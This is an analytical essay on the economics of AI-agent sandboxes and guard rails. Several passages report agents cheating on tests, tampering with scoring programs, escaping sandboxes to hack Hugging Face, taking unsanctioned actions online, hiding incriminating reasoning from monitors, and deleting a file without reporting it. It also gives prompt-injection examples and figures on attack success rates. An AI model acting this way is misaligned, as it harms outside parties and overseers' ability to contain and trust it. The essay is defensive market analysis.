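Prasakis recruited people through a personal professional network, a start-up community in Zurich, and a course forum and Slack channels at Georgia Tech, where SideKernel was a student project. A third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity. Prasakis treats the answers as anecdotal and thinks real sandbox use is probably well below 38.2%. Even a random sample of 68 people would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The survey is still informative about awareness, because if 21 people in such a technical group had never considered a sandbox, ordinary office workers who use agents probably haven't either.

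### What protection is worth to the person paying

Going without protection can also be a sensible choice. Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, an essay on the economics of security, gives a simple formula for what a security product is worth to its buyer:

benefit = C × p × (S + s − S × s)

C is the cost of an incident and p is its probability. Buying the product reduces the cost by a proportion S and the probability by a proportion s.

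Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of an accident that would cost $5,000 in lost work, and a sandbox would halve both the chance and the cost. The sandbox would cut the expected loss from $50 to $12.50 a year, so it is worth $37.50 a year to the developer. If setup takes two hours and the developer values an hour at $75, the sandbox takes four years to make up for the $150 of time. But if the same accident would cost the developer's employer $500,000, the sandbox is worth $3,750 a year to the employer. An employer that leaves the choice to its developers may therefore get much less protection than it would want to pay for.

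If 90% of the employer's $500,000 loss fell on customers who couldn't recover it, the sandbox would be worth only $375 a year to the employer, although the accident would do just as much damage. Anderson and Moore, who apply economics to information security, compare this kind of harm to air pollution, because people who connect insecure machines to the internet do not bear the full consequences. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) repeats the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might happily spend $100 on anti-virus software to protect themselves, but are unlikely to spend even $1 to stop attackers using their machines to flood Amazon or Microsoft with traffic.

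Agents can harm outsiders in the same way. Prasakis cites an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which one of its agents found and exploited a chain of vulnerabilities, escaped its sandbox, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's choice of sandbox. OpenAI had some reason to prevent this because it has a reputation to protect. A small company may have less reason, since it may never be identified if its hijacked agent attacks a stranger.

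The law can change who has a reason to buy. Anderson describes how banks handled disputed withdrawals from cash machines. In the United States the bank had to prove that the customer was wrong or lying, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually faced epidemics of fraud, while American banks suffered much less fraud and spent less on security. The comparison suggests that liability affects how well companies spend as well as how much, though the countries differ in other ways too. Varian proposed that network operators should pay for attacks launched from their networks. A similar rule for companies that run agents would turn some of the need for protection into demand.

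### Buying without seeing quality

Buyers who want protection will find it hard to judge the quality of a security product. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses the example of used cars to show how bad products can drive out good ones when buyers can't tell them apart. In Anderson's simple version, 100 good cars are worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or lemons, are worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which are which. Buyers who expect an even chance of a good car will pay $2,000, but no one offers a good car at that price. Once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000 and only lemons sell.

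Akerlof shows that even the low-quality cars, or lemons, may not sell. In his example, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Each owner values a car at its quality, and each buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. At any price p, owners offer only cars of quality below p, so the average quality on sale is p/2. Buyers can't tell the cars apart, so they value each one at 0.75p. That is less than the price, so nobody buys, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Akerlof therefore counts the lost honest trade as part of the cost of dishonesty.

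Customers can compare guard-rail products on price, speed and the look of the dashboard, but they can't see which attacks each product would miss. A company that spends heavily on finding its product's weaknesses therefore has trouble showing customers that its product is better. If customers won't pay extra for the testing, a rival that skips it can charge less. Sandbox companies have a similar incentive to compete on start-up times, which anyone can measure.

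Published test scores only partly help buyers avoid lemons. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) describes an experimental market for AI systems in which some of the lemons score as well as the good systems on external accuracy tests but are worse overall. Suppose half the products in a market are good, and all the good ones and half the lemons pass a test. A third of the products that pass are then lemons, compared with half of all products in the market.

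Grigg doubts that sellers know much more than buyers do. A buyer can test a gate by kicking it, but setting and resetting a burglar alarm doesn't show whether it will prevent a burglary. Hiring a burglar to test it wouldn't show this either, because the next burglar may try something else. Grigg uses the term "silver bullets" for traded products whose quality neither buyer nor seller knows. He offers only anecdotes as evidence that sellers don't know, and he knew of no study that had tested the claim.

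There is somewhat better evidence that buyers don't know how well their security works. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) cites Forrester research paid for by Microsoft and the security company RSA. Nearly all the companies rated their security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. The post acknowledges that this doesn't show whether sellers knew any better.

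Agent products probably fit both models. A vendor can measure how often its guard rail stops accidental deletions by running the same tasks many times, because an overeager agent isn't trying to defeat the test. The vendor then knows something its customers don't, as in Akerlof's model. It knows much less about attackers who will study the product and adapt, so Grigg's model fits better there.

When buyers can't judge quality, they may choose whatever is easiest to defend afterwards. Anderson observes that managers often buy products they know to be second-rate from big-name suppliers, to reduce their risk of being fired if something goes wrong. Grigg extends this to whole industries, arguing that bad publicity after a breach can harm a company more than the breach itself, and that rivals will point to any common product the victim lacked. Each company therefore buys what the others have,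 until they all own the same products and call them best practice. A company that tries something better pays for the experiment and takes more of the blame if it fails.

Customers can therefore follow one another much as investors do, so a product with many well-known customers may have had only a few real evaluations. Because of this herding, a start-up will struggle to get a new guard rail onto the standard list, but Grigg expects companies to keep buying a listed product even after it has been widely criticized.

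### Whether revenue can measure safety

Some people in AI safety still see companies as the best way to spread protection. *AI Safety Needs Startups*, written by Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes and published by BlueDot in March 2026, argues for this view and lists guard rails among the products to build. Both writers have a stake in the answer. Mawby is building a safety company, and Landes works at BlueDot, which runs courses and an incubator for people entering the field.

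Mawby and Landes call revenue "a reality check". People who buy a product want it, and those who don't buy it either haven't heard of it, don't think it is worth the money, or don't want it at all. A research group can survive for years by persuading grant-makers that its work matters, but a company without customers fails visibly. They also argue that products spread safety work to people who would never read the research. An executive can approve a guard rail as an ordinary purchase without believing in the larger dangers of AI. And once companies can buy a form of protection, governments can require it.

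The essay concedes that markets are "terrible at pricing safety" and that companies push risks onto society when no regulation stops them. Sales therefore show whether customers want a product, but not whether they are at risk or whether the product works. If none of the 21 people who had never considered a sandbox bought one, for example, the vendor would learn that demand was missing, but those people might still be at risk. An earlier essay on the same side, *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups*, admits in a footnote that a company guided by its customers is grounded in "your society's perception of reality" and not in reality itself.

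Readers of Mawby and Landes's essay raised two main objections. One was that AI's failures slow dangerous progress, so better safety methods could let laboratories race harder at the same level of risk. The reply was that money and appeals to national security drive the race with or without safety research, though the public might be slightly less willing to support a pause if AI stopped making obvious mistakes.

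Another reader argued that AI safety companies almost always end up making things worse, and that new ones should have to meet a very high standard. The reply was that there were too few examples to show a pattern. The strongest example it gave was Anthropic, which began as a safety company and now speeds up AI development, but it credited Anthropic with using its position to argue for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The reply also cited an estimate that spending on AI capabilities exceeds spending on safety by about 250 to 1, and concluded that people should accept more risk of failure for a chance at large benefits. That conclusion follows only if safety companies do more good than harm on average, which is what the reader disputed.

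Sandbox companies could drift from their original purpose even if their founders act in good faith. Mawby and Landes think such drift is often healthy, because it moves a company towards problems that people will pay to solve. But a commenter on *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?* warned that founders who pursue profit surprisingly often end up building powerful AI or speeding up AI research. A founder who starts a sandbox company to protect the public will soon notice that AI laboratories are among the most eager buyers, and that they mostly want machines for training.

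Even a product that works can increase the total harm. *The Case for AGI Safety Products* defended the sale of monitoring tools. Its author was a member of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that was becoming a for-profit company. When a reader asked whether such monitors would mainly make AI reliable enough for companies to use more of it, the author agreed that they might make commercial AI more useful, but thought they were unlikely to speed up the most advanced research. If a guard rail halves an agent's harm per task, but the agent's owner feels safer and triples the number of tasks, total harm rises by 50%. The owner may still benefit from the extra tasks and renew the contract, while outsiders who bear some of the harm fare worse.

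The Apollo author thinks safety products are a good idea only where giving customers what they want also reduces extreme risks. The argument also assumes that future AI will resemble today's systems closely enough for lessons about small failures to carry over. Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety*, which also favours safety companies, accepts that profit alone is unlikely to solve the most serious dangers. Revenue is most informative when the buyer suffers the harm, notices it, and sees it often enough to tell whether the product helps.

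| Harm | Who bears it | What the buyer can notice | What revenue reveals about protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes its user's files | The user | The loss, usually soon afterwards | A fair amount, if accidents are frequent |
| An attacker steals company secrets through an agent | The company | Perhaps nothing for months | Mostly how worried the company is |
| An agent leaks customers' records | Mainly the customers | Complaints, fines or lost business | Only the part of the harm that costs the company money |
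| A hijacked agent attacks another company | The other company | Little, unless someone traces the attack | Very little |
| People lose control of a very capable AI system | Potentially everyone | No earlier case to learn from | Almost nothing |

Even renewals are hard to interpret when harms are rare. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of a serious incident each year, and a good guard rail cuts it to 5%. The company has a 73% chance of going three years without an incident if the product is useless, and an 86% chance if it is good. Three years without an incident are therefore less than 1.2 times as likely with the good product, and the customer will probably feel satisfied either way. If incidents happened every month, the customer could tell the products apart within a year or so.

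### What a buyer can ask for

A buyer can start by asking for the threat model, a written statement of what the product defends against and what it assumes. SideKernel's is a good example for a small tool. Prasakis assumes that the agent is hostile, whether because of an attacker or the model's own error, and that it has full control inside the sandbox. The paper also lists the risks that SideKernel accepts for convenience, such as letting the agent read, change or destroy anything in the folder it works in. A buyer who reads this knows to keep a backup of that folder. If a vendor promises only to "secure your agents", the buyer can't tell when something goes wrong whether the product failed or never covered the problem.

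Independent tests are more useful when the people who rely on them also pay for them. Anderson contrasts two government schemes for evaluating secure computer products. Under the American Orange Book, the government tested products it meant to use. Under the later Common Criteria, the vendor paid a commercial laboratory and could choose whichever one would test its product least strictly. Anderson was involved in about half a dozen disputed evaluations under this approach and found none of them satisfactory. Several buyers could share the cost of a test and publish the results, or an insurer could commission one, as insurers already do for other equipment. The tester should be free to choose the attacks and should report the failures. Prasakis set the pass criteria before comparing SideKernel with its rivals, but still warns that developers who test their own products introduce bias.

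Incident records show how a product performed outside the laboratory. A useful record would include escapes, missed attacks and false alarms, along with the number of agents the product was protecting. Without that number, a buyer can't tell whether a vendor with no reported incidents has a good product or few customers. Companies have good reasons to keep such records private, and Grigg argues that a California law on data breaches changed this by forcing them to notify the people affected. After the data broker ChoicePoint disclosed a large breach in February 2005, its share price fell and other companies revealed similar breaches within a month. Until a comparable rule covers agents, a buyer can use the contract to require incident reports and can ask other customers what they have seen.

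The seller can also agree to bear some of the loss. Akerlof lists guarantees among the remedies for hidden quality, and they work partly because they are more expensive to offer on a bad product. Suppose a vendor promises $100,000 whenever its sandbox fails. If the sandbox has a 1% chance of failing each year, the promise costs about $1,000 a year per customer on average. If the chance is 10%, it costs about $10,000, so the worse vendor must charge more or refuse to match the offer. Many software contracts instead disclaim responsibility for whether the product suits its purpose.

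A guarantee protects a buyer only if the seller can pay. A start-up that has raised $10 million cannot pay a hundred customers $1 million each after one flaw exposes them all, so a large customer should ask whether an insurer backs the guarantee. If Grigg is right that sellers can't judge their own products, some will also underprice their guarantees without realizing it. The contract should specify who decides whether the product caused a loss, because the two sides can easily disagree about the cause when an agent has broad permissions. It should also cover claims from people who aren't party to it.

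## Testing whether the problem will last

An investor who backs a guard-rail company for ten years is betting that agents will keep causing the harms its product reduces. Those harms have at least five causes. Better AI models could remove some of these causes within a few years but would hardly affect others.

| Cause | Example | What would make it disappear | Who could bring that about |
|---|---|---|---|
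| Honest mistakes | An agent deletes a file that another team still needs | Models that foresee side effects and ask when unsure | Model makers |
| Prompt injection | An email gets an agent to forward tax documents to a stranger | Models that reliably separate the user's instructions from other text | Model makers, perhaps only with a new kind of model |
| Breaking rules to finish a task | An agent tampers with the program that scores its work | Training that stops rewarding successful cheating | Model makers |
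| Code from unknown sources | A downloaded add-on steals passwords | Reliable checks on all code before an agent runs it | Marketplaces and the people who install add-ons |
| Excessive permissions | An agent that only needs to read a database can also erase it | Access limited to what each task needs | The agent's owner |

One accident can have several of these causes, and a simple formula shows how they combine:

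expected harm = number of runs × chance of a failure in each run × average damage from a failure

Better models mainly reduce the chance that a run fails. Total harm can still rise as models improve if people run agents more often and give them access that lets each failure do more damage.

### Fewer mistakes and less cheating

Recent tests give good reason to think part of the problem is temporary. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on a model released in September, compares Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In realistic tests of browsing and office work, Astra was significantly less likely to lose data, make unauthorised transactions or get around controls. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If later models kept halving the rate, five more generations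 would cut it 32-fold. But OpenAI was testing its own product, and six days after the release it added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Some models break rules far more often than others. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times.

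| Model | Maker | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
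| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The table contains some evidence of progress over time. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% with Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 4 models all scored between 8.0% and 19.5%, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash, but age may not explain the whole difference because Flash is Google's line of smaller, cheaper models. A company that switched from Gemini 3.8 Flash to GPT-6.2 Astra would reduce cheating on these tests by almost 99% without buying any guard rail. Better models are therefore serious competitors to products that stop agents from breaking rules, though companies that choose models mainly on price would still have the problem.

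These rates are imprecise. Faisal notes that the 95% range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. With so few repeats, the 0.8% for Astra probably reflects only a handful of runs. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Even the lowest rate adds up when many people use agents. In one million comparable runs, a 0.8% rate would mean 8,000 cases of cheating, and a 62.8% rate would mean 628,000. Most everyday work is probably not comparable, because tests of cheating need tasks where cheating is possible. If one ordinary run in 50 allows cheating, the best model would cheat about 160 times in a million runs. Many of those cases would do no damage, but a company would have to find them to know which ones did.

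In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report it. Gray Swan counts this as cheating, but a careless employee could do the same without meaning to cheat. A better model might check who was using the file. If nobody had recorded that, the agent could only find out by asking, and an owner who wants agents to work through the night may not want them to ask. Agents will therefore still make some mistakes however much the models improve, and companies will still need backups.

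### Why better models may still break rules

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, found that more capable models did not cheat on its cybersecurity tests consistently more or less often than less capable ones. Every model analysed in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, tried to cheat on some of the tests. AISI concluded that cheating depends heavily on how a company trains its model. Developers can change their training, which is encouraging, but the problem won't shrink just because models become more intelligent.

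AISI staff set up one test incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. A weaker model would probably have failed much earlier. AISI warns that the consequences of cheating could grow even if the rate stays the same, because a more capable model may find shortcuts that are more damaging and harder to detect.

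A later AISI test did not find the steady improvement that OpenAI reported. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), Astra attacked targets outside the limits of its task more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. A supply-chain attack targets software or services that the real target depends on. All the actions were simulated, and AISI had turned off the filters that normally block them. OpenAI's coding tasks are very different from AISI's hacking tasks, so the results can both be right. Astra may overstep less often in ordinary work but more often when its assignment is to break into something. OpenAI's result is therefore more reassuring for a software company than for a company that uses agents to test its own defences.

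Monitoring could catch much of this behaviour. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an evaluator's catalogue of real cases, includes 25 in which an agent both overstepped and deceived. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 25. This supports buying or building a simple monitor now, though it is weaker evidence about monitoring future models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra includes less incriminating information in its written reasoning than Sol did, and can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers tell it to. Products that read an agent's reasoning may therefore lose value sooner than products that record its actions.

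### Whether anyone can fix prompt injection

Models have also become much better at resisting prompt injection. OpenAI's system card reports that resistance to attacks hidden in outside material rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means that the share of successful attacks fell 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. An attacker can try more than once, though. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, then

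chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

An attacker needed about 18 attempts for an even chance of success at the old rate, and needs about 330 at the new one. That would discourage someone who has to write each attack by hand, but not someone with a program that sends thousands of emails. Both estimates assume that attempts are independent, but real attackers learn from failures and sometimes find one trick that works repeatedly.

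Newer models do not all share this gain. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports a figure that OpenAI published in October for GPT-6 Sol, another model in the same family. If the tests are comparable, attacks succeed about 14 times as often against GPT-6 Sol as against GPT-6 Astra. Models also rank differently depending on the danger being tested. According to Faisal, Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's injection tests, although they cheated more than OpenAI's. Attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A company that picks a model for its low cheating rate may therefore get only average protection from injection.

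Success rates in public contests also vary widely. Gray Swan (2025) recorded 62,000 successful attacks in 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, or 3.4%. In its November 2026 contest, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, and rates for individual models ranged from 0.3% to 11.4%. The two averages can't establish a trend, because the contests involved different models and attackers and perhaps different tasks. But it seems clear that large numbers of people can still find attacks that work. Even at a success rate of 0.3%, a thousand independent attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

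Prompt injection will probably last because of the way language models work. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares it with an older attack on databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form that expects ordinary data, such as a name. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own commands separately from the data, so the database never treats the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts what comes next in a single stream of text.

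David C concludes that developers may never be able to fully mitigate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. They can train a model to prioritize the user's instructions, or mark outside text as untrusted, but the model may still misjudge a new attack. SQL injection, the easier problem, was first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, and safe methods became normal only after a decade of leaks. If prompt injection followed the same path without a complete fix, it could remain a problem for much longer than a venture fund's ten-year life.

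Later that month, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) similarly described prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully ‘solved’", much like online scams. OpenAI sells agents and would benefit from saying the opposite, so the admission deserves some weight. In the company's testing, an automated attacker got a browser agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply.

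But prompt injection can become a small problem even if it never goes away. Companies employ people even though people will always fall for some scams. In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), OpenAI expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist manipulation better than a person does, although using one might not always be practical or affordable. Companies also train staff to recognise fraud and stop junior employees from transferring a million dollars alone, so spending on agent security could likewise go towards limiting what agents can do alone.

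### Access and unfamiliar code

Security engineers limit the access of even the programs they trust, a principle called least privilege. A trusted program can contain a bug, and an attacker who takes control of the program gains whatever access it has. The same reasoning would apply to agents even if they became as reliable as the best ordinary software. Pirch and colleagues go further and treat the model like a user of an operating system, whose requests the system must check because the user may misbehave.

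Many current agents don't work this way. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, the code that restricts access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that handles incoming text, so an attacker who compromises the text-handling code may be able to get around the restrictions. OpenClaw has had more than 100 publicly listed vulnerabilities since November 2025, including 5 critical ones and 41 of high severity. Pirch and colleagues conclude that established operating-system techniques could mitigate many of the weaknesses, but that some things people want agents to do are insecure by design.

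Better models could make the problem of excessive permissions worse, because an owner who has watched an agent work for a month without an error has good reason to let it do more. Suppose a company's agents make a million runs a year and fail in 0.1% of them. At $50 of damage per failure, the company loses $50,000 a year. A better model fails only 0.01% of the time, so the company gives it access to payments, and an average failure now costs $5,000. The yearly loss rises to $500,000. The company may still be better off, because an agent that can make payments does more useful work. But it also has more to gain from protection, even though its agents fail a tenth as often.

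The access also attracts attackers. OpenAI said of its Atlas browser that an agent becomes a more valuable target as it becomes more useful, and recommended keeping the agent logged out of accounts that a task doesn't require. David C passes on a simple rule that a model reading an outsider's text should have only that outsider's privileges. An agent that reads emails from strangers would then have no access to the payment system. This would prevent a lot of damage, but it would also rule out some of the most popular uses of agents, such as reading invoices and paying them.

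Running unfamiliar code was dangerous before agents, but agents have made it more common. OpenClaw users can add skills, which are packages of instructions that may include programs written by strangers. Pirch and colleagues found marketplaces offering more than a million skills, and report that the scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious ones in February 2026. If one skill in a thousand were malicious, a user who installed 50 at random would have about a 5% chance of getting at least one. The true share is unknown because scanners can miss malicious skills.

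AI could help marketplaces inspect code, but it can also help attackers write code that passes inspection. Even a perfectly obedient model would be dangerous if it ran a malicious program its user had told it to install. Protection from such programs is probably the safest long-term reason to buy a sandbox, since isolating code from strangers was useful before agents existed. The problem of excessive permissions will probably last just as long, but withdrawing permissions is often free, so startups may earn little from solving it.

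### Guard rails against attackers who adapt

A lasting problem supports a market only if the products help. Tests of guard rails often use a fixed list of attacks, while a real attacker can study the product and look for something it misses. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that "AI firewalls", which try to sort incoming text into harmless and malicious, usually fail to catch fully developed attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. One attack that outside researchers reported to OpenAI looked like an ordinary work email about a restructuring, and it succeeded half the time in testing.

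A safety product can perform much better in tests than against an attacker. Anthropic's auto mode stopped 89% of dangerous commands in the company's own study. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test in which an outside firm ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each for Anthropic, and none of the attacks succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack specifically for auto mode, and it succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample.

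The first result was honest and statistically reasonable. If the 72 scenarios had been a random sample of all possible attacks, zero successes would suggest a true success rate below about 4%, even with each scenario counted only once. But attackers look for the rare attack that works and reuse it, rather than choosing at random. A score on a fixed list therefore measures protection against attackers who don't adapt, so a buyer who expects targeted attacks should pay for a tester who adapts their attacks.

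Most of the other published results come from companies with something to sell. *FrontierBreach*, a set of tests by the security company PromptArmor based on realistic office work, reports successful injections against leading models from every provider. PromptArmor says it is the only known test to have succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. An attack that works against one model in one company's test doesn't show how often criminals succeed, but it makes claims of complete protection hard to believe.

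Fixed rules may hold up better because clever wording cannot change them. Dang's *What recent agent incidents and our own experiment show* describes an experiment in which the vendor Cogent told five leading models to cheat and checked their tool calls against one fixed rule. The rule cut successful cheating by roughly 79%, a large improvement for something so simple, but about a fifth of the cheating still succeeded. The experiment is also weak evidence about a company whose agents do hundreds of different jobs, each of which may need its own rules.

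David C and OpenAI both advise limiting what a deceived agent can do rather than relying mainly on detecting the deception. OpenAI looks for cases where ChatGPT is about to send an outsider something it learned in a conversation, then asks the user or blocks the transfer. David C tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection and to prefer vendors who understand how they reduce the risk. Classifiers are still useful against honest mistakes, but the evidence that they can serve as the main defence against a determined attacker is poor.

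### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the disclosed damage was limited. Hugging Face said that the intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and that the company had found no changes to its public models.

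Researchers disagreed about whether to call the agent "rogue". Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, thought it wasn't rogue because it had done what it was asked to do, though by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, thought the word fitted an agent that went so far beyond what its developers intended, even if it had no malicious goals of its own. The distinction matters less to a buyer, because a sandbox has to contain the agent in either case.

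On 4 August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported similar incidents disclosed by two independent testing organisations. One was AISI, whose report Willison quotes. In 122 runs of two tests between 25 and 28 July, AISI found 19 cases in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, some of them against real people and organisations. The agents' attempts failed, and AISI knew of no resulting harm. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) adds that OpenAI had shut down another internal deployment after it escaped its sandbox, and that Anthropic had disclosed an unauthorised action by one of its own models in April.

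These events strengthen the case for containment. Some of the world's best-funded AI companies and a government institute had seen agents act outside the limits of their tasks, even though no outside attacker had provoked them. Hobbhahn told Stokel-Walker that a company building AI has to be able to contain it.

The same events are also a reason to doubt the products. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure". An anonymous OpenAI employee said it was impossible to fix every weakness a creative AI could use. A small software company may wonder what it would get from a service that costs a few cents an hour if OpenAI could not contain its own models.

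Two things weaken that inference. First, OpenAI's setup may have been poor. Stephen Casper of Harvard said it appeared to be "not particularly well sandboxed and not particularly well monitored", though outsiders did not know the details. Second, OpenAI had loosened the usual safeguards to measure how well the models could hack. A customer's coding agent normally has those safeguards and does tasks like fixing a test or updating a web page. An ordinary sandbox can still stop that agent from deleting the wrong folder, even if it would not stop a very capable hacking agent.

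The doubt is harder to dismiss for the most capable models. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its designers had reviewed it for security and planted no weaknesses in it. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. The quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. But AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Breaking into a network is also a different task from escaping a microVM. Still, a vendor can no longer assume that a weakness is safe because an expert would need weeks to find it.

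Demand could therefore split between two kinds of customer. Most companies mainly need to contain accidents, which today's products can do. Laboratories that test hacking agents need something closer to a test environment with no connection to the outside world, which Joshua Saxe, co-founder of the start-up Abundant Security, suggested to Stokel-Walker. Shared cloud sandboxes are poorly suited to that because customers reach them over a network. A start-up could specialise in sealed environments, but it would have few potential customers, and those laboratories employ some of the people best able to build their own.

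### Whether buyers responded

After the incident, OpenAI placed strict new controls on training and evaluation, according to its system card. When it realised how capable Astra might be, it added further measures, including stricter isolation and monitoring that alerts people who can stop a run. It paused work that did not comply. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* still listed sandboxed environments as the way to contain models during research. The incident evidently led OpenAI to invest more in containment. But these changes were internal, and they don't show that any vendor made a sale.

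The vendors' public figures cannot settle the matter. Daytona's reported growth from January to September 2026 is an average, so it doesn't show whether sales sped up after the incident. Most of its revenue also came from training, which was growing for other reasons. Dante Security and Mint Security announced funding rounds within about four months of the incident becoming public, but those rounds show what investors expected, and investors may have reacted to the same headlines.

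Companies may also never hear about many incidents. Booth reports that new laws in California and New York require large AI developers to disclose a safety incident only if it could kill or seriously injure over 50 people or destroy property worth over $1 billion. These laws did not require OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face break-in. If developers keep smaller failures private, demand may depend on which ones become public, and rise and fall with the news while the risk changes much more slowly.

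A vendor that believes the incident increased demand could support the claim with monthly counts of new paying customers, starting before July and excluding AI laboratories and their suppliers. A jump in August that disappeared by November would suggest that customers were buying out of alarm. If the August customers were still paying a year later, and had let the product block their agents' actions, the incident would have created demand that lasted beyond the news coverage.

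## Testing whether a separate product will survive

Agents will probably keep following injected instructions and running unsafe code for years, but that doesn't guarantee a market for separate products. People still make spelling mistakes, yet few buy a spelling checker, because word processors include one. Similarly, the makers of coding agents can build in sandboxes and guard rails, and cloud companies can bundle them with other services. Open-source projects can give them away, and the largest customers can build their own.

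### Protection built into coding agents

Anthropic's Claude Code has a sandbox, and its action classifier is now on by default. OpenAI's Codex limits which files the agent can change and blocks network access unless the user allows it. Google's Gemini CLI has an optional sandbox. A startup that sells a sandbox for laptops therefore competes with one its customers already have at no extra cost.

The makers have a good commercial reason to do this, because an agent that can work safely without constant approval is more useful. They can recover the cost through subscriptions.

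Built-in protection usually covers only one maker's agents. A company whose staff use three coding agents, plus others in sales and accounting, would have several sets of rules and logs. It may pay an outside vendor for one set that covers them all. It may also want someone besides the seller of each agent to check it.

A sandbox on a laptop also can't replace ten thousand machines in a data centre. Other companies can still sell sandboxes for work at that scale. As crystalxtang points out, Anthropic and OpenAI let customers choose among sandbox providers in their products for developers who build agents, Claude Managed Agents and OpenAI's Agents SDK.

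### Bundling by cloud and developer platforms

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has released three competing products since June 2026. The first, Lambda MicroVMs, gives each user or job a separate microVM with its own web address, according to AWS (2026).

Nitro Sandboxes followed on 9 November. A company that already runs containers on AWS can add one line to a configuration file to give each small group of containers its own microVM. AWS charges only for the underlying machines (Cross, 2026, *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Give AI Agents Hardware Isolation*).

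On 1 December, AWS previewed a guard rail called Greenlight. Customers write guidelines for their agents, and the service turns these into rules and uses mathematical logic to prove that the agents will follow them. AWS says customers need to test each rule only once (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*). That would save a lot of work, but a proof covers only the rules that somebody thought to write, so an agent could cancel the wrong person's job without breaking any of them.

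Other platforms have similar products. According to a comparison by InfoQ (2026), Microsoft's Azure runs agents' code in microVMs, and Google's Kubernetes service offers a gVisor-based sandbox. Google Cloud also added new controls for AI agents in November (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats*). Cloudflare made its sandboxes generally available in the spring, and the design company Figma uses Cloudflare's containers to run code that its users and their agents write.

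Bundling means including a function in a larger product at little or no extra price. Nitro Sandboxes is a clear example, while Lambda MicroVMs has its own price and has to compete on it. A bundled product can win without being the best because the customer has already approved the supplier, gets one bill, and often keeps its data on the same cloud.

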